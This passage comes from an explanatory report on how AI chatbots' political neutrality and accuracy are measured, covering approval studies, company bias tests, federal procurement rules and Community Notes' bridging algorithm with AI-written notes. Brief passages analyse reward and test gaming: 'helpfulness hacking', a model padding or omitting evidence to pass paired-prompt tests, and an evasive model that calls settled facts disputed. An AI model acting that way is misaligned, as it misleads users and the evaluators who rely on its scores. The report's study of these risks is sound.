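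To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 issues that divide Americans, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue they took 10 questions from Reddit posts, ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. Each question received eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, which were one answer for each side and a two-sided answer made up of a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

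Each of the 7,434 American participants gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The researchers grouped participants by their position on each issue, not by party, and converted their agreement with "I approve of this AI response" to a scale from 0 to 1. On this scale 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree", so a score of 0.68 does not mean that 68% of people approved.

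| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | Share of issues on which it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, by GPT | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini's default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Llama's default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Conservative side only, by GPT | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
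| Liberal side only, by GPT | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Grok's default had as small an average gap as the two-sided answer, but both sides liked the two-sided answer more, which is why the frontier matters. GPT's default had the largest gap of the five defaults, 0.12 in favour of the liberal side. The direction of the gap varied by issue, and most of the defaults did better with conservatives on school vouchers and the protection of hate speech.

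The averages are more reliable than the winners on individual issues. Each kind of answer received about 186 ratings per issue, or 93 from each side if the sides were equal in size. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.3, the gap on a single issue would have a margin of error of roughly 0.09, which is larger than many of the gaps. Over all 20 issues the margin would fall to about 0.02, so GPT's lean is much larger than chance would explain.

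When people read an answer giving both sides instead of only their own, their approval fell by less than 10% on average, among both conservatives and liberals. The drop was larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people disapproving of any mention of the other side. One participant objected to a two-sided answer about school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin". When people were asked whether the answer was fair, the average drop was 2% or less, so some people evidently disliked an answer that they still considered fair.

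All 20 issues were questions of value, and Stray and colleagues left factual disputes to future work, so the study contains no evidence about how the method performs when one side is wrong.

### When approval and truth diverge

The obvious objection to extending the method is that people can approve of falsehoods. Seeking approval from both sides can produce false balance, where two positions get equal room even though the evidence strongly favours one.

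Suppose group A accepts a factual claim and group B rejects it. The answer "true" scores 0.80 with group A and 0.40 with group B, "false" scores 0.30 and 0.75, and "disputed" scores 0.62 and 0.61. All three answers are on the frontier, and the method selects "disputed" because it has the smallest gap between the two groups' scores. If new evidence proved the claim but neither group changed its ratings, the method would still select "disputed", because evidence affects the result only through the ratings.

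Stray and colleagues anticipate the objection and give two replies. One is that most real controversies contain a dispute about values, even when they appear to be about facts. People differ over which sources and methods to trust, and Stray and colleagues suspect that most disputes of fact are really about sourcing and interpretation. This fairly describes "Do immigrants commit more crime?", where the answer depends on the choice of measure. It is less persuasive about the cause of recent warming. Someone who rejects the temperature records because of who compiled them is disputing a source, but that dispute is partly factual, because other researchers can check the records against satellites, ocean buoys and ice cores. If a source keeps passing such checks, people have reason to trust it whatever their values.

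The other reply is that raters will enforce accuracy. If an answer misleads readers in favour of group A, group B will approve of it less, and the method will move towards a different answer. Stray and colleagues therefore expect maximum equal approval to make models more factual, though they present this as a hypothesis to test.

This works only if a misleading argument loses more approval than an accurate but unwelcome one. If group B dislikes every argument for group A's position equally, its disapproval doesn't indicate whether an argument is accurate. Some evidence favours the reply. In the flagging experiment by Martel and colleagues, people were much more likely to flag a headline that favoured the other party if it was false. But the abortion result is evidence against the reply, because the people who marked down those answers objected to the other side's view being included, not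 to an error in it. Stray and colleagues also cite the "hostile media effect", the well-replicated finding that people with strong views see even-handed coverage as biased against them.

Partisans have a reason to look for falsehoods that hurt their own side, but they would leave alone a misconception that both sides share. Most people who rate a chatbot's answer also do not look anything up. When Resnick and colleagues made crowds search for evidence first, their ratings matched those of professional journalists better, so a factual version of the approval study would be more convincing if its raters also had to search for evidence.

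### The shape of the earth

An earlier essay, *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), considers the hardest case for this view, a settled fact that some people deny. Stray asks whether a model should present the best arguments for a flat earth alongside those for a round one when asked about the earth's shape, and answers "perhaps". Stray thinks constantly hedging such a well-supported fact would be tiresome, but would include the flat-earth arguments for a user who believes the earth is flat, because leaving them out would be disrespectful. Stray hopes that user would find the arguments for a round earth more convincing. If an important policy came to depend on the question, Stray thinks even people who know the earth is round should perhaps see the case against it.

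Whether both sides accept the same answer depends on who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from voting theory. If an answer has room for k positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population is entitled to be represented. With five positions, the threshold is 20%. A group of 2% would qualify only if the answer covered at least 50 positions, so believers in a flat earth would normally not be represented.

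This excludes them only because they are few, regardless of the evidence against them. If a quarter of a country's people came to deny that human activity is warming the climate, any answer with room for four positions would include theirs. A successful disinformation campaign could therefore get a falsehood into a model's answers. Stray recognises that an adversary could also make a position look more popular than it is, for instance by planting text in the training data.

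Stray defends the rule by arguing that people deserve equal respect whatever they believe, and that factions shut out of democratic debate may turn against democracy. These are reasons to let people speak and to describe their views accurately, but they do not require a model to avoid saying which view is correct. A model can explain why some people think the earth is flat and also say that they are mistaken.

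Whether such an answer would score well depends on what raters are asked. The essay proposes asking whether an answer fairly includes a person's view among others. Someone who believes in a flat earth could say yes even if the answer also called the belief false. The same person would more likely disagree with the statement the later study mainly used, "I approve of this AI response". Stray and colleagues found that all their rating questions gave similar results on policy issues, where an answer can describe both sides without rejecting either. An answer about a settled fact has to reject one side, so the two questions could give quite different results.

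### Fact-checks from a politically opposed bot

If people accepted correct verdicts even from sources they distrust, a model would have less need to call a settled claim disputed to keep both sides' trust. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested something close to this with two chatbots built on GPT 5.1. They told one bot to reflect a left-leaning outlook and limited its web searches to left-leaning news sites, and they gave the other right-leaning instructions and sources. Both bots had to begin with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable and cite a fact-checking organisation where possible.

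The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each headline with a bot, and rated it again. The headlines came from a set of 132, of which half were false and half favoured each party. In one experiment, 412 people used each of the two bots for four headlines. In the other, 293 people chose one bot and used it for all eight. The table shows the average change in trust, starting with the experiment that assigned both bots.

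| Bot's verdict | Headlines that were true | Headlines that were false |
|---|---|---|
| True | +0.93 and +1.09 | +0.45 and +0.27 |
| False | −0.96 and −1.02 | −0.78 and −0.85 |
| Unverifiable | −0.63 and +0.19 | −0.49 and −0.66 |

People followed correct verdicts almost as readily when the bot opposed their politics. For true headlines, trust rose slightly more after a conversation with a like-minded bot, a difference the researchers call negligible. A politically distant bot was noticeably less persuasive only when it confirmed a true headline that was also far from the person's politics. For false headlines, the bot's perceived politics made no significant difference.

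This is encouraging for a model that gives plain verdicts, but there are reasons for caution. Although participants saw which news outlets each bot used, both bots also cited organisations such as Snopes, which may have made the bot from the opposing side more credible. The headlines were about recent news, and people may defend long-held beliefs about immigration or the climate more firmly than beliefs about a new story. People can also accept a correction and still resent it, so a change in trust does not necessarily mean approval.

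When a bot called a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell by about as much as it rose after a correct verdict. They resisted somewhat more when a bot called a false headline true, but their trust in the headline still rose on average. This weakens the argument that raters will enforce accuracy, because people cannot mark an answer down for a mistake they do not notice.

In the experiment that assigned both bots, a verdict of "unverifiable" also lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63. In the other experiment it raised trust slightly, and the effects of inconclusive verdicts were too inconsistent to support a firm conclusion. Still, a developer cannot assume that calling a true claim disputed leaves users' beliefs unchanged.

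When people could choose, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates picked the left-leaning bot, and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Across the two experiments, the left-leaning bot correctly labelled 88–91% of true headlines and the right-leaning bot 80–86%. A market in which each side picks a model that shares its politics, as some people propose, could therefore leave one side with more wrong answers than the other. The left-leaning bot may have done better here because of the particular news sites the researchers allowed each bot to search.

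### Perceived slant

Researchers can also ask people which side an answer favours. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall did this in 2025 with 24 models from eight companies and 30 political questions. According to the Polarization Research Lab's announcement, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans compared anonymous answers in pairs, making 180,126 evaluations in total.

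*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), an article for Stanford's business school, reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

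Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, had the second-largest perceived left-leaning slant, although the company advertises its models as unbiased. A year later, Stray and colleagues found almost no gap between the two sides in approval of xAI's Grok. The model had changed in the meantime, and the second study measured approval instead of perceived slant. Perceived slant is about which side an answer favors, while approval also depends on the answer's quality.

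Telling a model to be neutral reduced the slant people perceived, particularly among Republicans. On the death penalty, a model from Alibaba argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A Google model with the neutral instruction presented strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided. People trusted neutral answers like this one more and were more willing to use the model again.

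Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant, which is good evidence of bias on questions such as the death penalty because it means conservatives were not just complaining about answers they disliked. It would be much weaker evidence on a factual question. A Democrat and a Republican could agree that the statement "human activity is the main cause of recent warming" helps the Democrats, and the statement would still be correct.

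Hall acknowledges that an answer people see as neutral may be factually wrong, and that a correct answer may not look neutral to them. Harrison reports that the three researchers plan to test answers on issues where the facts are clear, partly to see whether people judge a model biased simply for stating facts. If they do, adjusting models to reduce perceived slant would train them to be vaguer about established facts.

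### OpenAI's test

Surveys of thousands of people are too slow and expensive to repeat for every new version of a model, so developers use language models as graders. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. For example, in the neutral prompt about the US border with Mexico, the user asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while in the charged conservative prompt the user says the country is "being invaded".

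The grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- **User invalidation**: dismissing the user's political viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts
- **User escalation**: repeating and amplifying the user's political stance
- **Personal political expression**: presenting political opinions as the model's own
- **Asymmetric coverage**: stressing one perspective where several legitimate ones exist and the user has not asked for only one
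- **Political refusals**: declining to answer without a good reason

The worst of the older models scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and liberal ones produced more than conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use show any sign of political bias. That percentage is hard to interpret, because most conversations with ChatGPT aren't about politics. If one answer in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones.

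None of the five categories covers factual error. The definition of invalidation allows a model to disagree with a user about facts, and the definition of asymmetric coverage requires several perspectives only where they are legitimate. But the grader must judge the evidence to decide which perspectives are legitimate, and the test never checks that judgement. If the grader, GPT-5, wrongly treated a claim as open to dispute, it would penalise a correct one-sided answer and pass a model that made the same mistake. The risk is greater because OpenAI used GPT-5 to grade its own models, including a version of GPT-5. The test also leaves out web search, which greatly affected the factual verdicts of the models that DeVerna and colleagues tested.

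### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), is closer to measuring equal treatment. The company sends a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political positions and compares the answers. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as writing an essay, telling a funny story or evaluating evidence.

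Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade pairs of answers. The grader has three options: the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two are similarly helpful. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader assigns the third option a probability above 50%. The grader separately scores whether each answer acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses the request.

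| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to matter. The set-up may explain part of the remaining differences, because the Claude models, Grok and Llama had their usual system instructions while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic reports that such instructions can noticeably change a model's score.

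A grader from the same company as some of the models might favour them, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders agreed on 92% of pairs. Since most pairs were even-handed, they would often have agreed by chance, and agreement corrected for chance was only 0.55. In an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic attributes some of the disagreement to vague answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed. The Claude grader failed such pairs because that answer did not do what the user had asked.

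Anthropic's criteria for grading explanations, analysis and advice are accuracy, clarity and comprehensiveness. But the grader uses accuracy to compare two answers with each other, so a pair can pass even if both answers contain equally serious errors.

On a one-sided factual question, the comparison could penalise accuracy. One user might ask what research supports the view that human activity is the main cause of recent warming, and another might ask for research supporting the opposite view. Far more good evidence supports the first view, so honest answers would differ in strength. Anthropic wants answers to such requests to have similar depth and "strength of evidence", so a grader might reasonably call the first answer better and mark the pair as biased. The model could raise its score by leaving out good studies for the first user or overstating weak ones for the second. This problem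 is milder for policy disputes, which make up most of the 150 topics. Anthropic also separately lists factual accuracy on any topic among its goals for Claude.

The same tension affects training. During reinforcement learning, Anthropic rewards Claude for certain character traits, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. When supporters of one party mostly accept a fact and supporters of the other mostly reject it, stating it plainly may seem to reveal the speaker's politics. Another rewarded trait is presenting objective data without suggesting that users should change their minds. Stray and colleagues warn that a machine avoiding all persuasion would have to hide the facts most likely to change a person's view.

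OpenAI's and Anthropic's results cover models from 2025. In the approval study, which tested newer models, GPT's default answers still had the largest liberal lean of the five, while Claude's had a smaller one. Paired prompts might not detect such a lean, because a model can argue both sides equally well when asked and still favour one when a user asks an open question.

### The American order and its guidance

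*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), the White House order on federal purchases, defines two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

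Read literally, the order's two principles need not conflict over a settled fact. The order forbids manipulation but does not require both parties to approve of an answer, or a model's answers to go against each party equally often, so a correct answer that angers one party would satisfy both principles. The ban on partisan judgements covers only what developers do intentionally. It would not obviously apply to a slant that a model learned from its annotators, though the general requirement to be neutral might.

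Deciding what counts as dogma is difficult. The order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. Both terms carry political judgements, but both also involve claims that researchers can test, such as whether employers respond less often to identical applications from Black candidates. A model that accurately reported a study of that question would be truth-seeking, but an official might still regard its answer as ideological. The order includes no procedure for settling that disagreement.

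The detailed guidance focuses on paperwork. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a White House budget office memorandum, Vought (2025) tells agencies to request four things from anyone selling them a language model: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. None of these tests whether answers are true, although a model summary often includes some benchmark scores.

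Agencies may ask for more if they think a particular use requires it. Vought suggests the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of political prompts, and scores for honesty or accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions. The guidance mentions measuring accuracy only here, as an option. The mandatory complaint channel is a weak substitute for measuring accuracy. Volunteers' flags can skew towards whichever side is more motivated to complain, as the data from Community Notes suggested, and people may complain about an accurate answer because they dislike it.

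Departments have since put the guidance into practice. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May about applying it to its purchases. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that in October the Pentagon gave its buyers templates for contracts and for requests to vendors. Compliance is mandatory under the Pentagon's memo, but each part of the department can adapt the wording to its own needs.

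A proposal from the General Services Administration, which manages many federal contracts, goes further. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that a March draft would have required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance, while the June version required them to ensure it. The government could test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, and would have to reveal those benchmarks only if it cited bias as grounds for action against the contractor.

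Such benchmarks could check facts, which most of the other tests do not. But a developer could not see the answer key in advance or tell whether the officials who wrote it had followed the evidence. A new administration could also replace the key, so a model that passed under one government might fail under the next without having changed.

### What an evasive model would score

One way to see whether these tests check facts is to imagine a model that calls every factual claim disputed and politely summarises both positions, however strong the evidence.

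| Test | Likely result for the evasive model |
|---|---|
| Maximum equal approval | Good, if both sides find the summary about equally acceptable and no other answer pleases both more |
| Perceived slant | Close to neutral, unless people see the hedging itself as favouring one side |
| OpenAI's five categories | Good, unless the grader treats the evasion as an unjustified refusal |
| Anthropic's paired prompts | Good for even-handedness if both users get equally helpful answers |
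| Minimum federal paperwork | Passes if the vendor supplies the documents |

A test for error parity would detect this model's failure only if the tester counted "disputed" as an error and one side had more of the claims that the model failed to confirm or reject. If both sides had the same number, the model would have error parity despite being wrong every time.

A system could combine the two approaches by checking the facts first. A panel would check whether each candidate answer gives the right verdict on the claim, and people on each side would then rate only the answers that do. In the invented example, the blunt answer "true" scored 0.80 with group A and 0.40 with group B. Another answer might also say "true" but explain why many people doubt the claim and what evidence addresses their doubts. If it scored 0.74 with group A and 0.52 with group B, it would have the smallest gap among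 the correct answers, so the model would give that answer.

The remaining gap of 0.22 would not show that the answer was biased, since every more balanced answer in the example is factually wrong. A developer could reduce the gap by improving the explanation or citing sources that group B trusts. The method would still need a panel that group B trusts.

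## Field evidence from Community Notes on X

Community Notes is a programme in which users of X write and rate corrections to misleading posts. A note becomes visible to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a rule known as bridging. The programme uses no panel, whereas a method that checks facts first and measures approval second needs one that both sides trust. X's programme is the largest working system that applies bridging to factual corrections. Meta's *Community Notes* follows the same rule.

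Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Since September 2025, AI programs have also written notes, but only people can rate them. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on the programme, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in June 2026 a single AI writer, built by X, produced 52% of the notes that appeared.

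### How the bridging algorithm works

Raters call a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The original algorithm, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out, predicts each rating as

μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a constant for all ratings, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, iₙ is the note's helpfulness score, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single axis. The product fᵤfₙ raises the predicted rating when the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.

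The program has no data on which party each rater supports. It searches for the values of all these numbers that best reproduce the recorded ratings, and in American data the resulting axis closely follows political ideology, with negative positions on the left. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the basic rule, which displays a note if its helpfulness score is above 0.4 and its position is within 0.5 of zero.

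In an invented example, two notes each receive 20 ratings, 16 of them "helpful". The constant is 0.2, every rater has a leniency of zero, and raters on the left have a position of −0.5 and those on the right 0.5.

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Helpful" ratings from the left | 8 of 10 | 16 of 16 |
| "Helpful" ratings from the right | 8 of 10 | 0 of 4 |
| Overall share | 80% | 80% |
| Helpfulness score | 0.6 | 0.3 |
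| Position | 0 | −1 |
| Appears on X | Yes | No |

For note 1, the model has to predict 0.8 for both sides, so the note's position is zero and its helpfulness score is 0.6, because 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. For note 2, the model has to predict 1 for the left and 0 for the right, so the score is 0.3 and the position is −1, because 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. Note 2 fails both tests. If ten times as many people on the left had supported it, its share of "helpful" ratings would have risen to 98%, but its score and position would have stayed the same.

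If the four raters on the right had not rated note 2, all its ratings would have been "helpful", and the data could not show whether it was a good note or merely a left-wing one. The algorithm handles this case by penalising large values when it fits the ratings. It penalises the square of a helpfulness score five times as heavily as the square of a position (0.15 against 0.03), which favours explaining one-sided support by the note's position. Note 2 would get a score of about 0.35 and would still not appear. With equal penalties, its score would be about 0.64 and its position −0.32, and it would appear.

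Wojcik and colleagues chose this imbalance because they considered displaying a bad note worse than missing a good one. They also removed raters whose early ratings matched the algorithm's provisional decisions less than 66% of the time. That filter, together with one for people who wrote poor notes, removed about half of all raters and ratings. The rating filter may exclude careless or hostile raters, but it measures agreement with the algorithm's decisions rather than with the facts, so it could also exclude someone who was right when most others were wrong.

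The single axis is another simplification. In *Algorithmic resolution of crowd-sourced moderation on X in polarized settings across countries*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) point out that X developed the system in the United States, where one dimension describes political disagreement well, and that researchers have hardly examined how the system represents ideology elsewhere. In a country with several parties and more than one major political division, two raters could be close on the fitted axis but disagree about the question a note addresses.

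### Partisan ratings on Birdwatch

Data from the pilot show why a simple vote would have worked badly. Allen, Martel and Rand studied how Democrats and Republicans rated each other's notes, and MIT Sloan's *New research highlights how Twitter is working to reduce spread of misinformation* (2022) reports the results:

| Who rated | Notes by Democrats rated helpful | Notes by Republicans rated helpful |
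|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 83.1% | 43.3% |
| Republicans | 25.9% | 87.1% |

The partisan gap was 57 percentage points for notes by Democrats and 44 points for notes by Republicans. These gaps are much larger than those the survey experiments found between liberals' and conservatives' ratings of news articles, and closer to the 70-point gap in the running example. One reason may be that researchers assigned the articles, whereas Birdwatch's raters chose which notes to rate and may have sought out the other side's worst notes.

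Bridging reduced the partisan difference in how helpful people found notes, but did not remove it. In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, Wojcik and colleagues compared notes selected by their algorithm with notes selected by simpler rules. Democrats found the algorithm's notes about three percentage points more helpful, and Republicans about ten points more. But in a second survey in April 2022, nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. That survey used a lower cut-off than the one for public display, so the notes that appeared on Twitter may have been rated more helpful.

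People learned from notes even when they found them unhelpful. In the second survey, people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading claim than people who saw only the tweet, and the effect did not differ significantly between the parties.

### Which party's posts receive notes

Renault, Mosleh and Rand found that Community Notes flagged 131% more posts by Republicans than by Democrats. They analysed notes in English on posts from January 2023 to June 2024, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *New study finds Republicans flagged for posting misleading tweets twice as often*. In their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The objectivity of Community Notes?* (2025), they conclude that political bias among raters cannot explain the difference, because a note needs support from a diverse group.

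The bridging rule makes that explanation unlikely, but it applies only to ratings. Contributors also choose which posts to write about, and in the pilot they chose along partisan lines. Democrats were three times as likely to fact-check a Republican's tweet as a Democrat's, while Republicans were only 1.5 times as likely to fact-check a Democrat's tweet as a Republican's. If each party's supporters had written the same number of notes, these rates would have put about 35% more notes on Republicans' tweets than on Democrats'. For the choice of posts alone to put 131% more there, roughly 85% of all notes would have had to come from Democrats.

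The choice of posts could therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. The choice is not necessarily biased, since contributors may write about one party's posts more often because more of them are misleading.

### A field trial of an AI writer

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested whether people on both sides would accept corrections from a language model. From November 2025 to January 2026 they ran their own AI writer on X. For each post users had flagged, a Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to look for sources from across the political spectrum. GPT-5-mini then wrote a note if it determined that the post needed one. It wrote no note for about 36% of posts, mostly because people were unlikely to find the post misleading.

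The program published 1,614 notes, each labeled as AI-written, on 1,597 posts. People had written 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the two kinds of note 108,169 ratings. The table shows the average share of "helpful" ratings per note.

| Raters' position | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups preferred the AI notes on average, but the advantage was about half as large on the right as on the left. When Li and Bakker adjusted for differences in raters' strictness and in the quality of individual notes, the advantage among right-leaning raters fell further, to only 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.10 among left-leaning and neutral raters. Their fitted equation implies that raters beyond a position of about 0.55 on the right or 1.0 on the left preferred human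 notes.

Both the left and the right rated the AI notes higher than the human notes, but their ratings differed by more than six percentage points for AI notes and by less than one for human notes. A tester who looked only at the size of this gap would prefer the human notes. Maximum equal approval would favour the AI notes, because it first discards any answer that both sides like less than another.

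Raters could also attach reasons to their ratings. They were more likely to credit an AI note than a human one with good sources (58% against 51%). Among notes they criticised, they called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15% against 22%), but incorrect about as often (24% against 23%). Much of the AI notes' advantage seems to have come from tone and sourcing.

Raters said the post did not need a note in 37% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes. Often the program had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. Deciding whether a post needs correcting requires judging how readers will understand it, and a program can get that wrong even when every fact in its note is correct.

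The size of the AI notes' advantage also depends on how they are compared with human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% of these comparisons and the human note in 13.2%.

### Why fewer AI notes appeared

Despite their better ratings, only 13.07% of the AI notes were shown publicly, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute the difference mainly to timing.

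People can write a note as soon as they see a misleading post, but X releases a post to AI writers only after enough users have flagged it. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI note. Later notes get less exposure, and the AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. The algorithm's penalty pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, and a note with few ratings has little to offset this. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for display at ten ratings. About 30% of the AI notes never received that many, compared with 14% of the human notes.

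The difference shrinks when the comparison allows for this:

| Notes compared | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed |
|---|---|---|
| All notes | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Notes with at least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| Notes with at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Notes written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

Neither adjustment is perfect. Notes with at least 30 ratings are mostly on popular posts, and some notes may attract few ratings because they are dull or unnecessary. The comparison of notes written within an hour of each other covers only 405 notes, so its margin of error is about eight percentage points. Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18), but the difference in how many would have appeared was not statistically significant. Timing probably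 explains most of the AI notes' original deficit, but the trial does not show that they would appear more often than human notes if both arrived at the same time.

X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, has reduced the delay by working from a broader feed, which requires fewer signals from users. Half of the posts in the broadest feed enter it within about three hours of publication, compared with ten hours for the narrowest. In June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared. Speed only partly explains its higher share of notes that appeared, because it also discards drafts that seem unlikely to succeed and deletes notes that do poorly early on.

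### Training models on community feedback

Ratings from people who disagree could also train the models that write the notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, proposed a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback:

1. Train a reward model to predict how raters with different viewpoints would each rate a note.
2. Use these simulated ratings to calculate the helpfulness score that the bridging algorithm would probably give the note.
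3. Train the language model to write notes with higher expected scores.

Ordinary preference training pools annotators' choices regardless of who made them. The proposed reward takes annotators' viewpoints into account, so a response gets little reward if only one side supports it.

In the running example, changing the panel from 60% group A to 40% reversed the pooled label. Suppose 90% of group A and 20% of group B, the same shares as before, rated a note saying "true" as helpful, and the two groups are equally far from zero on opposite sides. With a constant of 0.2, the helpfulness score would be 0.35 on both panels, which is the average of the two groups' rates minus 0.2. The bridging reward therefore removes much of the dependence on whom the developer recruits.

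The reward does not depend on the evidence. If 70% of each group found a note calling a claim "disputed" helpful, that note would score 0.5, and training would push the model towards it whether or not the claim was true. Maximum equal approval has the same weakness.

Li and colleagues describe a related danger they call "helpfulness hacking". A model trained to maximise ratings might write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong, and better models could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a bot's verdicts changed people's trust in headlines even when the verdicts were wrong, which gives some reason for concern. Li and colleagues suggest giving raters AI assistants that argue for and against a note and check its sources. They also expect a model optimised only for the score to settle on a bland, inoffensive style, and propose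 rewarding originality as well.

X has put at least part of this idea into practice. One of the two models in the Community Writer is a version of Grok trained further on Community Notes data, and another customised Grok model predicts whether a draft will earn "helpful" status. Miller and colleagues say that the training uses information about what people previously found helpful, but they do not specify the reward. They also do not compare the accuracy of notes from the further-trained model with those from standard Grok, which would be the most direct test of whether training on cross-party approval makes a model more or less truthful.

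### How people's suggestions change AI-written notes

Human feedback can also improve a single note without retraining the model. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 19,146 versions produced for 10,600 posts up to early May.

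About 40% of the suggestions challenged a factual claim, and 21% concerned whether the post needed a note. Almost half offered nothing checkable, such as a link or a falsifiable claim. Grok adopted 38% of criticisms of sources and 31% of suggestions about wording, but only 1% of suggestions that expressed a value judgement. In this respect, the revision process separates facts from values better than a simple rating does, because a rater who dislikes a note has to give a reason the model can use.

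The final versions scored higher for helpfulness than the first drafts, although many notes got worse at some point during revision. Revisions that adopted a challenge to a factual claim gained about 0.09 more than other revisions, which is large given that the threshold for display is 0.4. Those that drew on suggestions from raters at the ends of the political axis gained about 0.03 less. These suggestions were not necessarily less accurate, because the score rewards appeal to both sides and a correct but one-sided addition would also lower it. The analysis covered only 285 revisions. Suggestions were not assigned at random, so the associations may not be causal.

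Better drafts rarely led to public notes. Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Few people rated the collaborative notes, and most of those who rated the first version did not return for the second, so almost all of the support for each revision had to come from new ratings. Collaborative notes also tend to cover posts that nobody else has written about, and those posts may be harder to correct.

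### Biased and coordinated raters

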